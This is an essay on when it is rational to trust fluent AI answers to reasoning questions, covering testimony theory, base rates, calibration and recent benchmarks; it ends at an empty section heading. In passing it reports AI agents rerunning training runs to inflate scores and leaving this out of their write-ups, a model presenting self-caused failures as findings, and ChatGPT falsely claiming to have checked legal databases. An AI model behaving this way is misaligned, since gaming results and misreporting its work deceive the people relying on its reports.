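# When Is It Rational to Trust a Fluent AI on Questions That Need Reasoning?

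## The question and the concepts it needs

Trust in AI answers is a topic in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief. It extends the old problem of when to believe another person's word to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which produce text in reply to written questions. Their answers are mostly fluent, meaning easy to read and take in, and often come with an argument that the reader cannot check. When is it rational to believe such an answer?

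Whether to trust a fluent answer depends largely on the question. Suppose someone asks a system two questions, and it answers both in the same even, competent prose. The first is about the melting point of gallium. Any chemistry handbook gives the figure, just under 30 °C, so a correct answer only has to reproduce it. The second is about a medical test. One person in a hundred has a certain disease. The test comes out positive for 90% of the people who have it (the test's sensitivity) and negative for 90% of the people who do not (its specificity). If a patient tests positive twice, how likely is it that the patient is ill? A handbook will not help much here, because someone has to derive the answer from these numbers.

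### Recall and reasoning

The gallium question is a recall question because answering it means retrieving a recorded fact. The test problem is reasoning-heavy because its answer depends on several steps, each of which can fail. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recall from reasoning by how much the answerer must transform information. It treats them as the ends of a continuum, because most tasks need some of each. The test problem also requires recalling what sensitivity means and which rule of probability applies. Changing the gallium question slightly, to whether a lump of gallium will melt in someone's hand, makes it require reasoning, because the answerer must compare two recalled temperatures.

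A typical science problem requires both recall and reasoning. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes one common pattern as recalling a formula, substituting values and computing. One of its problems asks for the pH of a weak acid with concentration C = 0.10 and dissociation constant Kₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver has to remember that the pH is −log √(KₐC), then substitute the values to get about 2.9. A solver who forgets the square root but makes no arithmetic mistakes will get about 5.7, and the working will look just as tidy.

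Abdaljalil and colleagues assembled 144 pairs of such problems. They took most of the starting problems from existing test sets and had a language model generate a partner for each that had the same steps but needed different scientific knowledge. They then compared models that reason at length with models, or settings of the same model, that do not. In 69 cases the reasoning version gained on at least one problem of a pair, and in 63 of those it gained on only one. If the longer reasoning had improved how the models handled the steps, both problems should have benefited, so Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that it mostly helped the models recall the right knowledge. They point out that 63 out of 69 is an upper bound, since a gain on both problems can show up only where the ordinary version had failed both. The problems also have at most five steps. Still, the result is a reason to doubt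 that all wrong answers on a "reasoning test" come from poor reasoning.

The share of questions that are reasoning-heavy varies by field and by who is asking. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort the questions in a set of biomedical benchmarks and classified 32.8% of them as reasoning-heavy. The share may be different for the questions patients or doctors actually ask.

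The distinction matters for trust because it affects how an answer can be checked. Anyone can look up gallium, but to check the answer to the test problem, a reader has to go through the derivation and see that each step holds. Following a derivation is often easier than finding one, so some readers who could not have solved the problem can still check the answer. Those readers have no need to trust it, because they can believe the result on the strength of the argument, whatever its source. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) includes this point in its definition of trust, under which no question of trust arises where the user is already confident of the answer and runs no risk by depending on the system.

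Most people are not in that position for most subjects. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite the philosopher John Hardwig's point that nobody has the time or capacity to master every field, so everyone depends on what others report. People now turn to AI systems for much of what they used to learn from other people.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

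Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues explain the basic mechanism of large language models in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. In training, the model receives a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts its internal weights according to how wrong the prediction was. After a very large number of repetitions, it can continue almost any text plausibly. When a user asks a question, it continues that text in the same way, one token at a time. Their account describes the chatbots of 2023. Developers have since trained models to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. The user may see the full trace, a summary or none of it.

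In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that a trace can help a model recall facts as well as reason. They took models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off and asked them simple factual questions that need no derivation. Switching reasoning on helped considerably. They then replaced the trace of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the words "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Even this filler raised accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6% (reasoning off) to 26.2%, apparently because the additional tokens gave the model room for more computation. Real traces did better still, largely because they brought up related facts, and traces that contained false facts more often ended in false answers.

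So recall and reasoning are kinds of question and do not correspond to separate mechanisms in the machine. The experiment with the empty trace also shows that a trace can improve an answer even when the answer isn't based on the trace's words. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which the shown reasoning reflects what produced the answer, and readers cannot assume a derivation is faithful because it is persuasive.

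### Trust, reliance and warrant

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance. According to Annette Baier, misplaced trust leaves a person betrayed, or at least let down, whereas misplaced reliance only disappoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which does not betray its owner by breaking. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allows for artificial ones. Nguyen disagrees in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, arguing that people can also trust objects. A climber who trusts a rope, for example, has stopped asking whether it will hold, and Nguyen counts this as a distinct form of trust.

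Philosophers also disagree about what to call the source. The philosopher Craig separates informants from mere sources of information and ties the concept of knowledge to informants alone. There is also disagreement about whether a machine can give testimony, that is, tell someone that something is so. In a wider sense, an informant is any source, human or machine, whose statements someone uses to form beliefs. This definition leaves both disputes open.

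A person deciding whether to believe an answer about two positive tests does not need to settle most of this first. They rely on the program whether or not it can betray anyone, and that reliance can be well or badly supported. Warranted trust here means reliance that the person's reasons or entitlements justify. An entitlement is a right to believe something even if the person cannot give reasons for it.

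Trust can be unwarranted even when it turns out well. Jacovi and colleagues give the case of a user who trusts a system because its interface is polished. A company with a large budget may well produce both a fine interface and a fine model, so this user will often be right. But the user would trust the system just as much if the company swapped in a worse model and kept the interface, which is why Jacovi and colleagues call the trust unwarranted. Warranted trust can also lead to a false belief, as when a reader has excellent evidence that a system solves problems of a certain kind and then, through no fault of their own, meets one of its rare failures. *Trust* separates justified trust, which rests for instance on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that is in fact trustworthy.

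The two approaches can give different results. Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a reader relies on a forged but wholly convincing test report, the trust is unwarranted on their definition, but on the definition by reasons it is warranted, though unlucky. The definition by reasons suits the present question better, because that question concerns what a reader can rationally do with the information at hand. The causal definition still supplies a useful test, which is whether the trust would have fallen if the system had been worse.

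We usually trust someone or something with a particular task, as we trust a plumber with the pipes. An AI's good record on melting points is little evidence that it can handle conditional probability, and even a good record on conditional probability doesn't settle whether a particular answer is correct. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, object to existing evaluations on this ground, arguing that a system may pass every test of accuracy and fairness without giving a particular user adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. They take from Craig the idea that a good informant must have some mark by which the inquirer can tell whether to rely on it.

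Jacovi and colleagues give an example of how useful such a mark can be. A model classifies cases into two groups and gets half of them right, which is no better than chance. An explanation of how the model works then shows that it does well on certain kinds of cases and badly on others. Its overall accuracy is still 50%, but a user now has reason to believe its answers on the kinds of cases it handles well.

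The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* surveys a long dispute over what a hearer needs before believing an informant. Reductionism holds that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the informant is reliable, such as a track record, and that these reasons must not rest on anyone's say-so. On this view, a reader with no evidence of an AI system's reliability is not justified in believing its answer to the test problem.

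Anti-reductionism holds that a hearer may believe an informant by default unless there is a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification, such as evidence that the informant often gets this kind of thing wrong. On this view, not knowing an AI's track record doesn't by itself make it unjustified to believe the AI, provided that the default applies to machines.

Defeaters count on both views. Both therefore need some way of working out how far a given piece of evidence should move a reader.

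### What a signal is worth

Probability theory offers one. It starts from the base rate, the share of an informant's answers to a given kind of question that are correct. If 80 in 100 are correct, the odds that any one answer is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. These are the prior odds, the odds before the reader has looked at anything about this answer in particular. Then the reader notices a signal: the tone, say, or the length of the argument, or the result of a check. The likelihood ratio of the signal is how much more often it appears with right answers than with wrong ones. One multiplication combines the two:

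**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a system answers 100 reasoning-heavy questions and gets 80 right, so the prior odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. The reader asks each question again in a fresh conversation, and the system repeats 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of agreement is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, so the posterior odds that a repeated answer is right are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Counting the answers gives the same result, since 72 of the 84 repeated answers are right.

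| Second run | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Disagrees | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Agreement raises the reader's confidence only from 80% to 86%, because wrong answers also recur fairly often. Disagreement has a larger effect. A signal that was equally common among right and wrong answers would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the reader's confidence at 80%, however impressive it looked. The result also depends on using a base rate for the right kind of question. A reader who takes 80% from a test full of questions about melting points and applies it to problems about medical tests is using the wrong base rate, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio won't correct that error.

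Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, while discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a system that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no help in identifying which answers are wrong.

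The same can be true of a reader. Suppose a reader knows that the system in the example is right 80% of the time and therefore accepts 80 of its 100 answers, but picks them at random. On average, this reader accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The reader's overall level of trust matches the system's accuracy, but the accepted answers are no more likely to be right than all 100 were. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a reader accepts as right, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. A reader who accepts an answer only when the second run agrees accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, or 60%. That is better, though perhaps worse than someone would expect after learning that an accepted answer is 86% likely to be right. The 86% is the share of accepted answers that are right, while the 60% is the share of wrong answers that are accepted.

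If a model's discrimination is weak, avoiding errors can mean withholding many correct answers, even when calibration is good. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Its confidence score was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 71% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Yona and colleagues report that published methods mostly reach between 70% and 85% on realistic factual questions. Those questions test recall, so the figures do not carry over directly to derivations.

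However well a system's internal scores separate right answers from wrong ones, readers ordinarily see only its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely an answer was to be correct when they had only the model's explanation to go on. They define the calibration gap as the difference between the model's internal confidence and its readers' confidence, and the discrimination gap as the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. In their made-up example of a calibration gap, the model gives its chosen answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 46%, while a person who has read its explanation gives that answer 95%.

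## Trust based on evidence of reliability

A reader who gives an AI's answer prior odds of 4 to 1 needs a reason for that figure. Reductionists hold that without such a reason, the reader should not believe the answer at all. They also require that the reason not depend on anyone's testimony. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, pair this demand with the condition that the hearer has no further evidence that the statement is false or improbable.

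### Hume, Fricker and the shortage of evidence

The view goes back to David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In the chapter on miracles, Hume writes that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from other people's reports. He sees no necessary link between a report and the truth, and thinks people believe witnesses because they have repeatedly found that the facts match what witnesses say. He considers this evidence weaker when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have a stake in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too insistently. He also considers it weaker when the reported event is unusual, because the hearer must then weigh past experience of witnesses being right against past experience of how rarely such events happen.

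The standard objection is that hardly anyone has checked whether testimony is reliable. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), points out that most people have never watched a birth, examined the circulation of the blood or compared a map of the world with the world. They take other people's word for these things. Coady argues that Hume faces a dilemma. If the experience that supports testimony is each person's own, there is far too little of it. If it is the experience of humanity as a whole, each person knows of it only through testimony, so the argument assumes its own conclusion.

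In "Against Gullibility" (1994) and later papers, Elizabeth Fricker replies by giving up Hume's global project, which on the usual reading tries to justify reliance on testimony in general from evidence that contains none. Children believe what adults tell them long before they can assess it, and no adult can set aside everything learned that way. Local justification is still possible, because a hearer can have grounds on a given occasion for thinking that the speaker is competent on the matter and sincere about it. Those grounds may draw on anything the hearer knows, including things learned from other people, so long as the hearer does not simply presume the speaker trustworthy. Suppose a stranger on a platform tells a passenger that the last train has just left. The passenger knows that people can usually see a train leave and seldom have a reason to lie about it. That is enough to justify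 believing the stranger, provided the passenger stays alert for signs to the contrary.

Critics answer that such grounds still rest indirectly on testimony, because people learn so much of what they know about others from other people. Fricker can accept this, since she is arguing against gullibility. But her version is looser than Álvarez and Espinosa's definition. This matters for AI because most of what anyone knows about a language model's performance comes from published tests, which are themselves testimony. Álvarez and Espinosa's definition rules out relying on these tests, but Fricker's version allows it if the reader has grounds for trusting the testers.

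### Competence and sincerity in a machine

The passenger can judge a stranger in seconds because of a lifetime's experience with people, but little of that experience carries over to a language model. The sincerity condition is especially hard to apply. Bernard Williams argued in 1973, as Álvarez and Espinosa recount, that a machine cannot be insincere. A person can believe one thing and assert another without malfunctioning, whereas a machine whose output departs from its normal inner state has merely broken down. Magnus (2025) reaches a similar view in *On trusting chatbots*, arguing that chatbots do not have beliefs in the usual sense and that both knowledge and sincerity require belief. If that is right, the reader only has to assess one of Fricker's two conditions, the system's competence.

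Recent experience with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, suggests that this is too quick. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new technique for training language models. The researchers compared the results with a published method that neither model had seen, and neither model came close to matching it. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and the transcripts show that both had recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

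Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Readers of the write-up don't have to settle that, but they do need evidence about whether the system can do the work and whether its report matches the work it did. A test that scores only final answers provides evidence about the system's ability but little about the accuracy of its report.

Users can get evidence of a system's competence from their own record of its answers, which is the kind of evidence Hume had in mind. A track record is also one of the tests that the philosopher Alvin Goldman offers to laypeople choosing between experts. If a user checks 20 of a system's answers to probability problems and finds them all right, that is a good sign, but a system that is right 90% of the time would also get all 20 right about one time in eight, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Three correct answers are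 very little evidence, because a system that gets 60% of such problems right will pass all three checks 22% of the time.

Published tests use far more questions than a user's own checks, and the testers know the answers, so a user can learn how well the AI does on problems the user could not have marked. But the user also has to decide whether the testers are competent and honest, which is usually easier to establish than whether the AI is, and whether the test questions resemble the one at hand.

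An institution can also vouch for a system, as a hospital does when it adopts one for its doctors. How much trust this justifies depends on what the institution checked and whether it would notice a decline. For example, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. An employee there has good reason to let the model make this kind of chart, because people who can judge charts tried it and would notice a bad one. The endorsement does not cover designing experiments, where the same researchers found the models lacking. A company's decision to sell a chatbot is even weaker evidence that it is reliable on a particular kind of question, because that decision covers every use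 at once.

### Magnus on the usual ways of judging a source

People often encounter a claim without a track record or test to rely on. Magnus describes five methods people use to judge unfamiliar online sources and argues that most of them work poorly on chatbots.

Readers sometimes accept a claim on authority, because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be such a source because it has a model of discourse but no independent connection to the world that the discourse is about. Magnus's example is a 2023 case in which a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked whether the decisions existed, ChatGPT answered that it had checked again and found them in legal databases, although it could not consult any.

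Readers also judge reliability by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to pick up the language of a subject along with its content. Developers train language models to produce text that resembles existing text, so a model can learn the style of a subject without its content.

Plausibility of content works in one direction only. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure label from the philosophy of science, and it explained that the thesis took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Nobody needs to know the thesis to reject that. But a plausible claim gains little from being plausible, Magnus argues, because a chatbot does not distinguish an assertion from a guess. (Users can now ask a model how confident it is, though that figure needs evidence of its own.)

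A more careful reader tests the source on what the reader already knows and trusts it on the rest if it does well. Magnus calls this "calibration", which here does not mean the match between confidence and accuracy. It works for ordinary sources because their reliability is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's knowledge does. ChatGPT, however, gave a fairly good account of the well-known argument from inductive risk but was badly wrong about the related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis.

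The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. If the reader also consults traditional sources, the chatbot's purpose is unclear.

Some of these arguments have aged better than others. The examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and many current systems do search databases before they answer. The argument about authority also rules out sources that a reductionist would accept. A chemistry handbook has no concern for truth either, but people rightly treat it as an authority on melting points because its entries are nearly always correct. The points about style and calibration hold up better, since they concern what a reader can infer and do not depend on how often a particular version fails. Magnus concludes only that a user should have a reason for trusting a chatbot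 and be able to explain it clearly, a conclusion Hume would have welcomed.

An AI system's accuracy rate is an obvious candidate for a reason to trust it. Magnus objects that no single rate makes sense, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the request.

### Which rate applies

The objection is an instance of the reference-class problem: any particular case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in them differ. Suppose that 90% of the questions people put to a system are routine, and it answers 98% of them correctly. The other 10% are hard, and it answers 60% of those correctly. Its overall rate is

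**0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.942**

or 94.2%. For 1,000 questions, the numbers come out as follows.

| Kind of question | Asked | Right | Wrong | Share right | Odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% | 49 to 1 |
| Hard | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 58 | 94.2% | about 16 to 1 |

The overall rate is accurate for the full set of questions, but it is slightly too low for routine questions and much too high for hard ones. Hard questions make up a tenth of the set and account for 40 of the 58 errors. If a reader applies the overall rate to a hard question, agreement between two runs does not correct the mistake. With the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example, the reader ends up 96% confident, whereas starting from the odds for hard questions would give 69%.

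Splitting questions into two groups is only a first step, because "hard" covers everything from probability to contract law. Probability problems can be divided further, into those with one medical test and those with two. Coady raised a version of this difficulty against Hume, who wanted hearers to rely on their experience of each kind of report but didn't settle what counts as a kind. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible, but a narrower class usually contains fewer cases, which makes its statistics less reliable. If a user narrows the class to ten past cases and the system got six right, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

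Users also see a skewed sample of a system's performance. They find out whether an answer was right mainly when they can check it, and routine answers are easier to check. Suppose the user in the example can check half of the routine answers and a tenth of the hard ones. The user then checks 450 routine answers, of which 441 are correct, and only ten hard ones, of which six are correct. The user's record shows 447 correct answers out of 460, or 97%. If the user overlooks half of the mistakes in the hard answers, the record looks even better, because each overlooked mistake counts as a correct answer.

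If the questions that a user cannot check tend to be the ones that the system gets wrong, its reliability systematically drops near the limits of the user's knowledge. This undermines the reasoning that lets users calibrate their trust in ordinary sources.

Success stories add to the skew. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a child with chronic pain whom 17 doctors had failed to diagnose correctly. ChatGPT gave the right diagnosis after his mother entered his medical records. The story made the news because the answer was right, and we can't tell from it how many other parents tried the same thing and got a wrong answer.

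### How reliable leading models are in late 2026

Current test results vary as widely as the example suggests. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. That score is strong evidence of competence on problems of that type, whatever the model represents internally. The model has also helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

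Models also do well on well-defined programming tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on work in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, as the totals suggest, three of the five failures were on the one task it never solved. A high average success rate therefore doesn't show that a model is reliable on every kind of problem.

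In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure something closer to ordinary professional work by giving six models 11 tasks based on its researchers' own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

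The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' outputs so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its report would have given readers a clearly stated but false conclusion, even though GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on research mathematics.

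Epoch tested six models again in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Researchers graded the work by hand against that standard, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

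These percentages are shares of the marks available, so an 82% average does not mean that 82% of the statements in a report are true. The Remote Labor Index instead measures the share of freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index began. Newer models have come out since, and many of the projects involve architecture, video or 3D design, which are very different from answering a question in words.

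Rankings also change with the domain. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164. Lee breaks these scores down by domain in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. It came first on their benchmark of 206 tasks, which range from chip design to law, but did poorly at software engineering.

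Reliability also depends on the conditions of the work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas.

Someone with a question can compare it with the types of task on which models have been tested. A clearly stated problem with one determinate answer, such as the one about the two positive tests, resembles the mathematics and programming tasks on which the best models score above 90%. A request to interpret data or choose the best of several plans looks more like the work on which Epoch found them weak. The resemblance is loose, and a question can move from the first group to the second when someone leaves out a detail and the system has to decide what they meant.

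All of these figures date quickly. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because developers retrain them and adjust their settings, sometimes without announcing it. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the developers may have fixed only that answer. Epoch's two rounds were about a month apart. The leading Anthropic and OpenAI models looked equally good at this work in the October results, but by November their successors were 17 points apart. Some of that gap may come from differences between the rounds. A new version is usually better overall but can still be worse at some tasks, so a user who trusts it because of an earlier version's record is assuming that it hasn't become worse at the kind of question at issue.

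### Whether a high base rate is enough

Suppose a reader has identified the right class for a question and found that the AI currently answers 98% of questions in that class correctly. Nothing about the answer shows whether it is one of the 2% that are wrong. Arguably, this doesn't matter. Chemistry handbooks contain misprints, and a misprinted melting point looks like any other, yet it is rational to believe the handbook. If readers required a warning sign for each error, they couldn't rely on most instruments and reference books.

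An AI's high success rate justifies high confidence in its answer, which is usually enough for deciding what to do, but it may not let a reader know that the answer is correct. A ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize has a 99.9% chance of losing, but many philosophers would deny that its owner knows it has lost before hearing the result. The same people would claim to know a football score from the newspaper, even if misprinted scores are more common than winning tickets. One explanation is that the newspaper would have printed a different score if the match had ended differently, whereas the ticket holder would have the same evidence if the ticket had won. An AI's answer may be like the newspaper's score if a sound derivation produced it, but a reader who knows only the success rate cannot tell whether one did.

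How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. If relying on a right answer gains G and relying on a wrong one loses L, relying is worthwhile on average when the odds of being right exceed L ÷ G. For example, if a right answer saves one hour and a wrong one wastes ten, the odds must be better than 10 to 1. For the system in the table, the odds are well above this threshold on routine questions, at 49 to 1, but well below it on hard ones, at 1.5 to 1.

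A reader who ignores the difference and relies on all 1,000 answers, because 16 to 1 is better than 10 to 1, gains 942 hours and loses 580, for a net gain of 362. That is better than never using the system, so the base-rate argument is right to that extent. But a reader who relies only on the routine answers gains 882 hours and loses 180, for a net gain of 702. That is 340 hours more, because relying on the hard answers loses more time than it saves.

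The argument therefore works best for a reader who cannot tell hard questions from routine ones. Most people can to some extent, and a question's difficulty is a strong signal of whether the answer is right, even when the answer itself contains no clue. In the example, hard questions account for 69% of the wrong answers and only 6% of the right ones. The reader can use this signal before the system answers, although someone new to a subject will often mistake a hard question for a routine one.

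Even a very high accuracy rate gives less assurance when a person needs many answers to all be right. If each of 20 routine answers has a 98% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Someone who fills in a tax return from those answers has about a one in three chance of ending up with at least one mistake in it, and knowing the base rate doesn't help them find it.

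## Trust by default, and whether it extends to machines

People believe most of what others tell them without checking the speaker's track record. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, describes asking a stranger where she grew up. She says Spokane, and adds that it is in Washington State and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. The listener has no particular evidence for or against her trustworthiness. Anti-reductionists say the listener may believe her without it.

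If that permission covers machines, a reader with no evidence about an AI system can rationally accept its answer to the problem about two positive tests. Whether it covers machines depends on what justifies trusting people by default, and defenders of default trust disagree about that.

### Reid and Coady

The view goes back to Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid describes two natural dispositions. The principle of veracity is a disposition to speak the truth and say what one really thinks. Reid believes it operates even in great liars, who tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. The principle of credulity is the matching disposition to believe what others say. It is strongest in small children, and experience gradually restrains it. Reid argues that if people trusted testimony only because they had found it accurate,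 children would instead start out sceptical and become more trusting as the evidence came in.

A critic can accept this account of how trust begins and still ask whether the trust is justified. Reid answers that people are in no better position with their senses, which they also trust long before checking them.

Of Reid's two principles, only credulity clearly carries over to chatbots. People are disposed to believe fluent text from a machine, but this is sensible only if the machine has something like veracity, a tendency to tell the truth. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to produce answers that human raters prefer. Truth helps with both, but neither kind of training targets it directly. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward only correct results, so something like veracity may develop in those areas.

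Coady makes a different kind of argument in *Testimony*, where he imagines Martians whose reports have no connection with the facts. A visitor trying to learn their language could never work out what the words meant, because nothing would link the words to the things around them. Martian children would have the same trouble. Coady concludes that such a community could not have a language for making reports, so where people do make reports, many of the reports must be true.

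This argument supports trust in a community's reports taken together. It doesn't show that any one speaker is reliable, or that people are reliable about difficult subjects, since true remarks about trees and the weather would be enough to fix the meanings of words. It applies even less to a language model, because people have already fixed the meanings of the words the model uses. A model could get every problem about conditional probability wrong without changing what those words mean.

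### Burge's argument from intelligible speech

Tyler Burge tries to derive the default from the nature of reason. Under his Acceptance Principle, from the 1993 paper "Content Preservation", a person is entitled to accept something intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Begby explains in a review of *Cognition through Understanding*, a collection of Burge's papers, that hearers don't need to know the principle or reason from it. They form beliefs instinctively, and the principle describes when they are entitled to.

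Graham sets out Burge's argument in two steps. First, an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because nothing can express a thought unless a system of beliefs, intentions and dealings with the world lies behind it. Second, a rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being forms beliefs by methods that are reliable in normal conditions and doesn't make assertions about matters it isn't competent to judge. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth. Both signs are fallible, and contrary evidence can override them.

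The obvious objection is that a rational person may have excellent reasons to lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's private interests. A liar may pursue those interests rationally, but lying goes against this function, and to that extent the liar is not fully rational. Without special evidence of a motive to lie, the hearer may presume that the speaker isn't falling short in this way.

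Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts Burge's defence of it, because something can have a function without performing it reliably. Most of the alarms from a rabbit's danger detector may be false, yet rabbits survive. Reason might likewise present the truth often enough for that to be its function without doing so most of the time. Graham also sees a gap between reason's function of supporting truth and its supposed function of passing truth on to others. The AI agents in Epoch AI's research test illustrate this gap. They recognised that some reruns were misleading, but left them out of their write-ups or barely mentioned them.

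Alternatively, people's statements may be reliable because of contingent facts about human social life, perhaps including the value of a good reputation and the penalties for lying. Nobody can assume in advance that the same facts hold for machines.

The first step of Burge's own argument is hard to apply to chatbots. In *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), Malmgren separates two entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on our understanding of the words and another to rely on the rationality of their source. Chatbots don't undermine the entitlement to rely on our understanding, since anyone who reads English can understand a chatbot's solution to the test problem as well as a teacher's.

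Whether the source is rational is a separate question. Until recently, only someone with some grasp of probability could write an intelligible solution to that problem, so the writing was evidence of competence. Language models can produce the same kind of text with or without that competence, which is Magnus's point about style. If right and wrong answers are equally intelligible, intelligibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that an answer is right.

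Someone could defend the first step by locating the rational source in the people who wrote the model's training texts. This defense has some force for recall questions. Many chemists have written down the melting point of gallium, and a model that reproduces the figure passes on something that rational beings found out and presented as true. Burge compares testimony to memory because both can preserve a result together with its warrant. Begby quotes Burge's example of people who know Pythagoras's theorem on a mathematician's word without knowing a proof.

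But when a model derives an answer that nobody has derived before, there is no earlier result to preserve. The people who wrote the training texts can at most vouch for the methods, and a model can recall every method correctly and still misapply one.

Burge also requires reliability only in normal conditions. On Graham's reading, these are the conditions that shaped people's ability to understand speech, both in evolution and in childhood. Someone who leaves these conditions without noticing is still entitled to believe what they are told. So, plausibly, a person who mistakes an AI-written email for a colleague's is entitled to believe it. A chatbot user, however, knows that no human speaker composed the answer, and so has reason to think that conditions aren't normal in this sense. But some children now learn to talk partly with machines, and if the machines' statements are mostly true,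 the default entitlement might come to cover those statements too.

### Burge on computer proof

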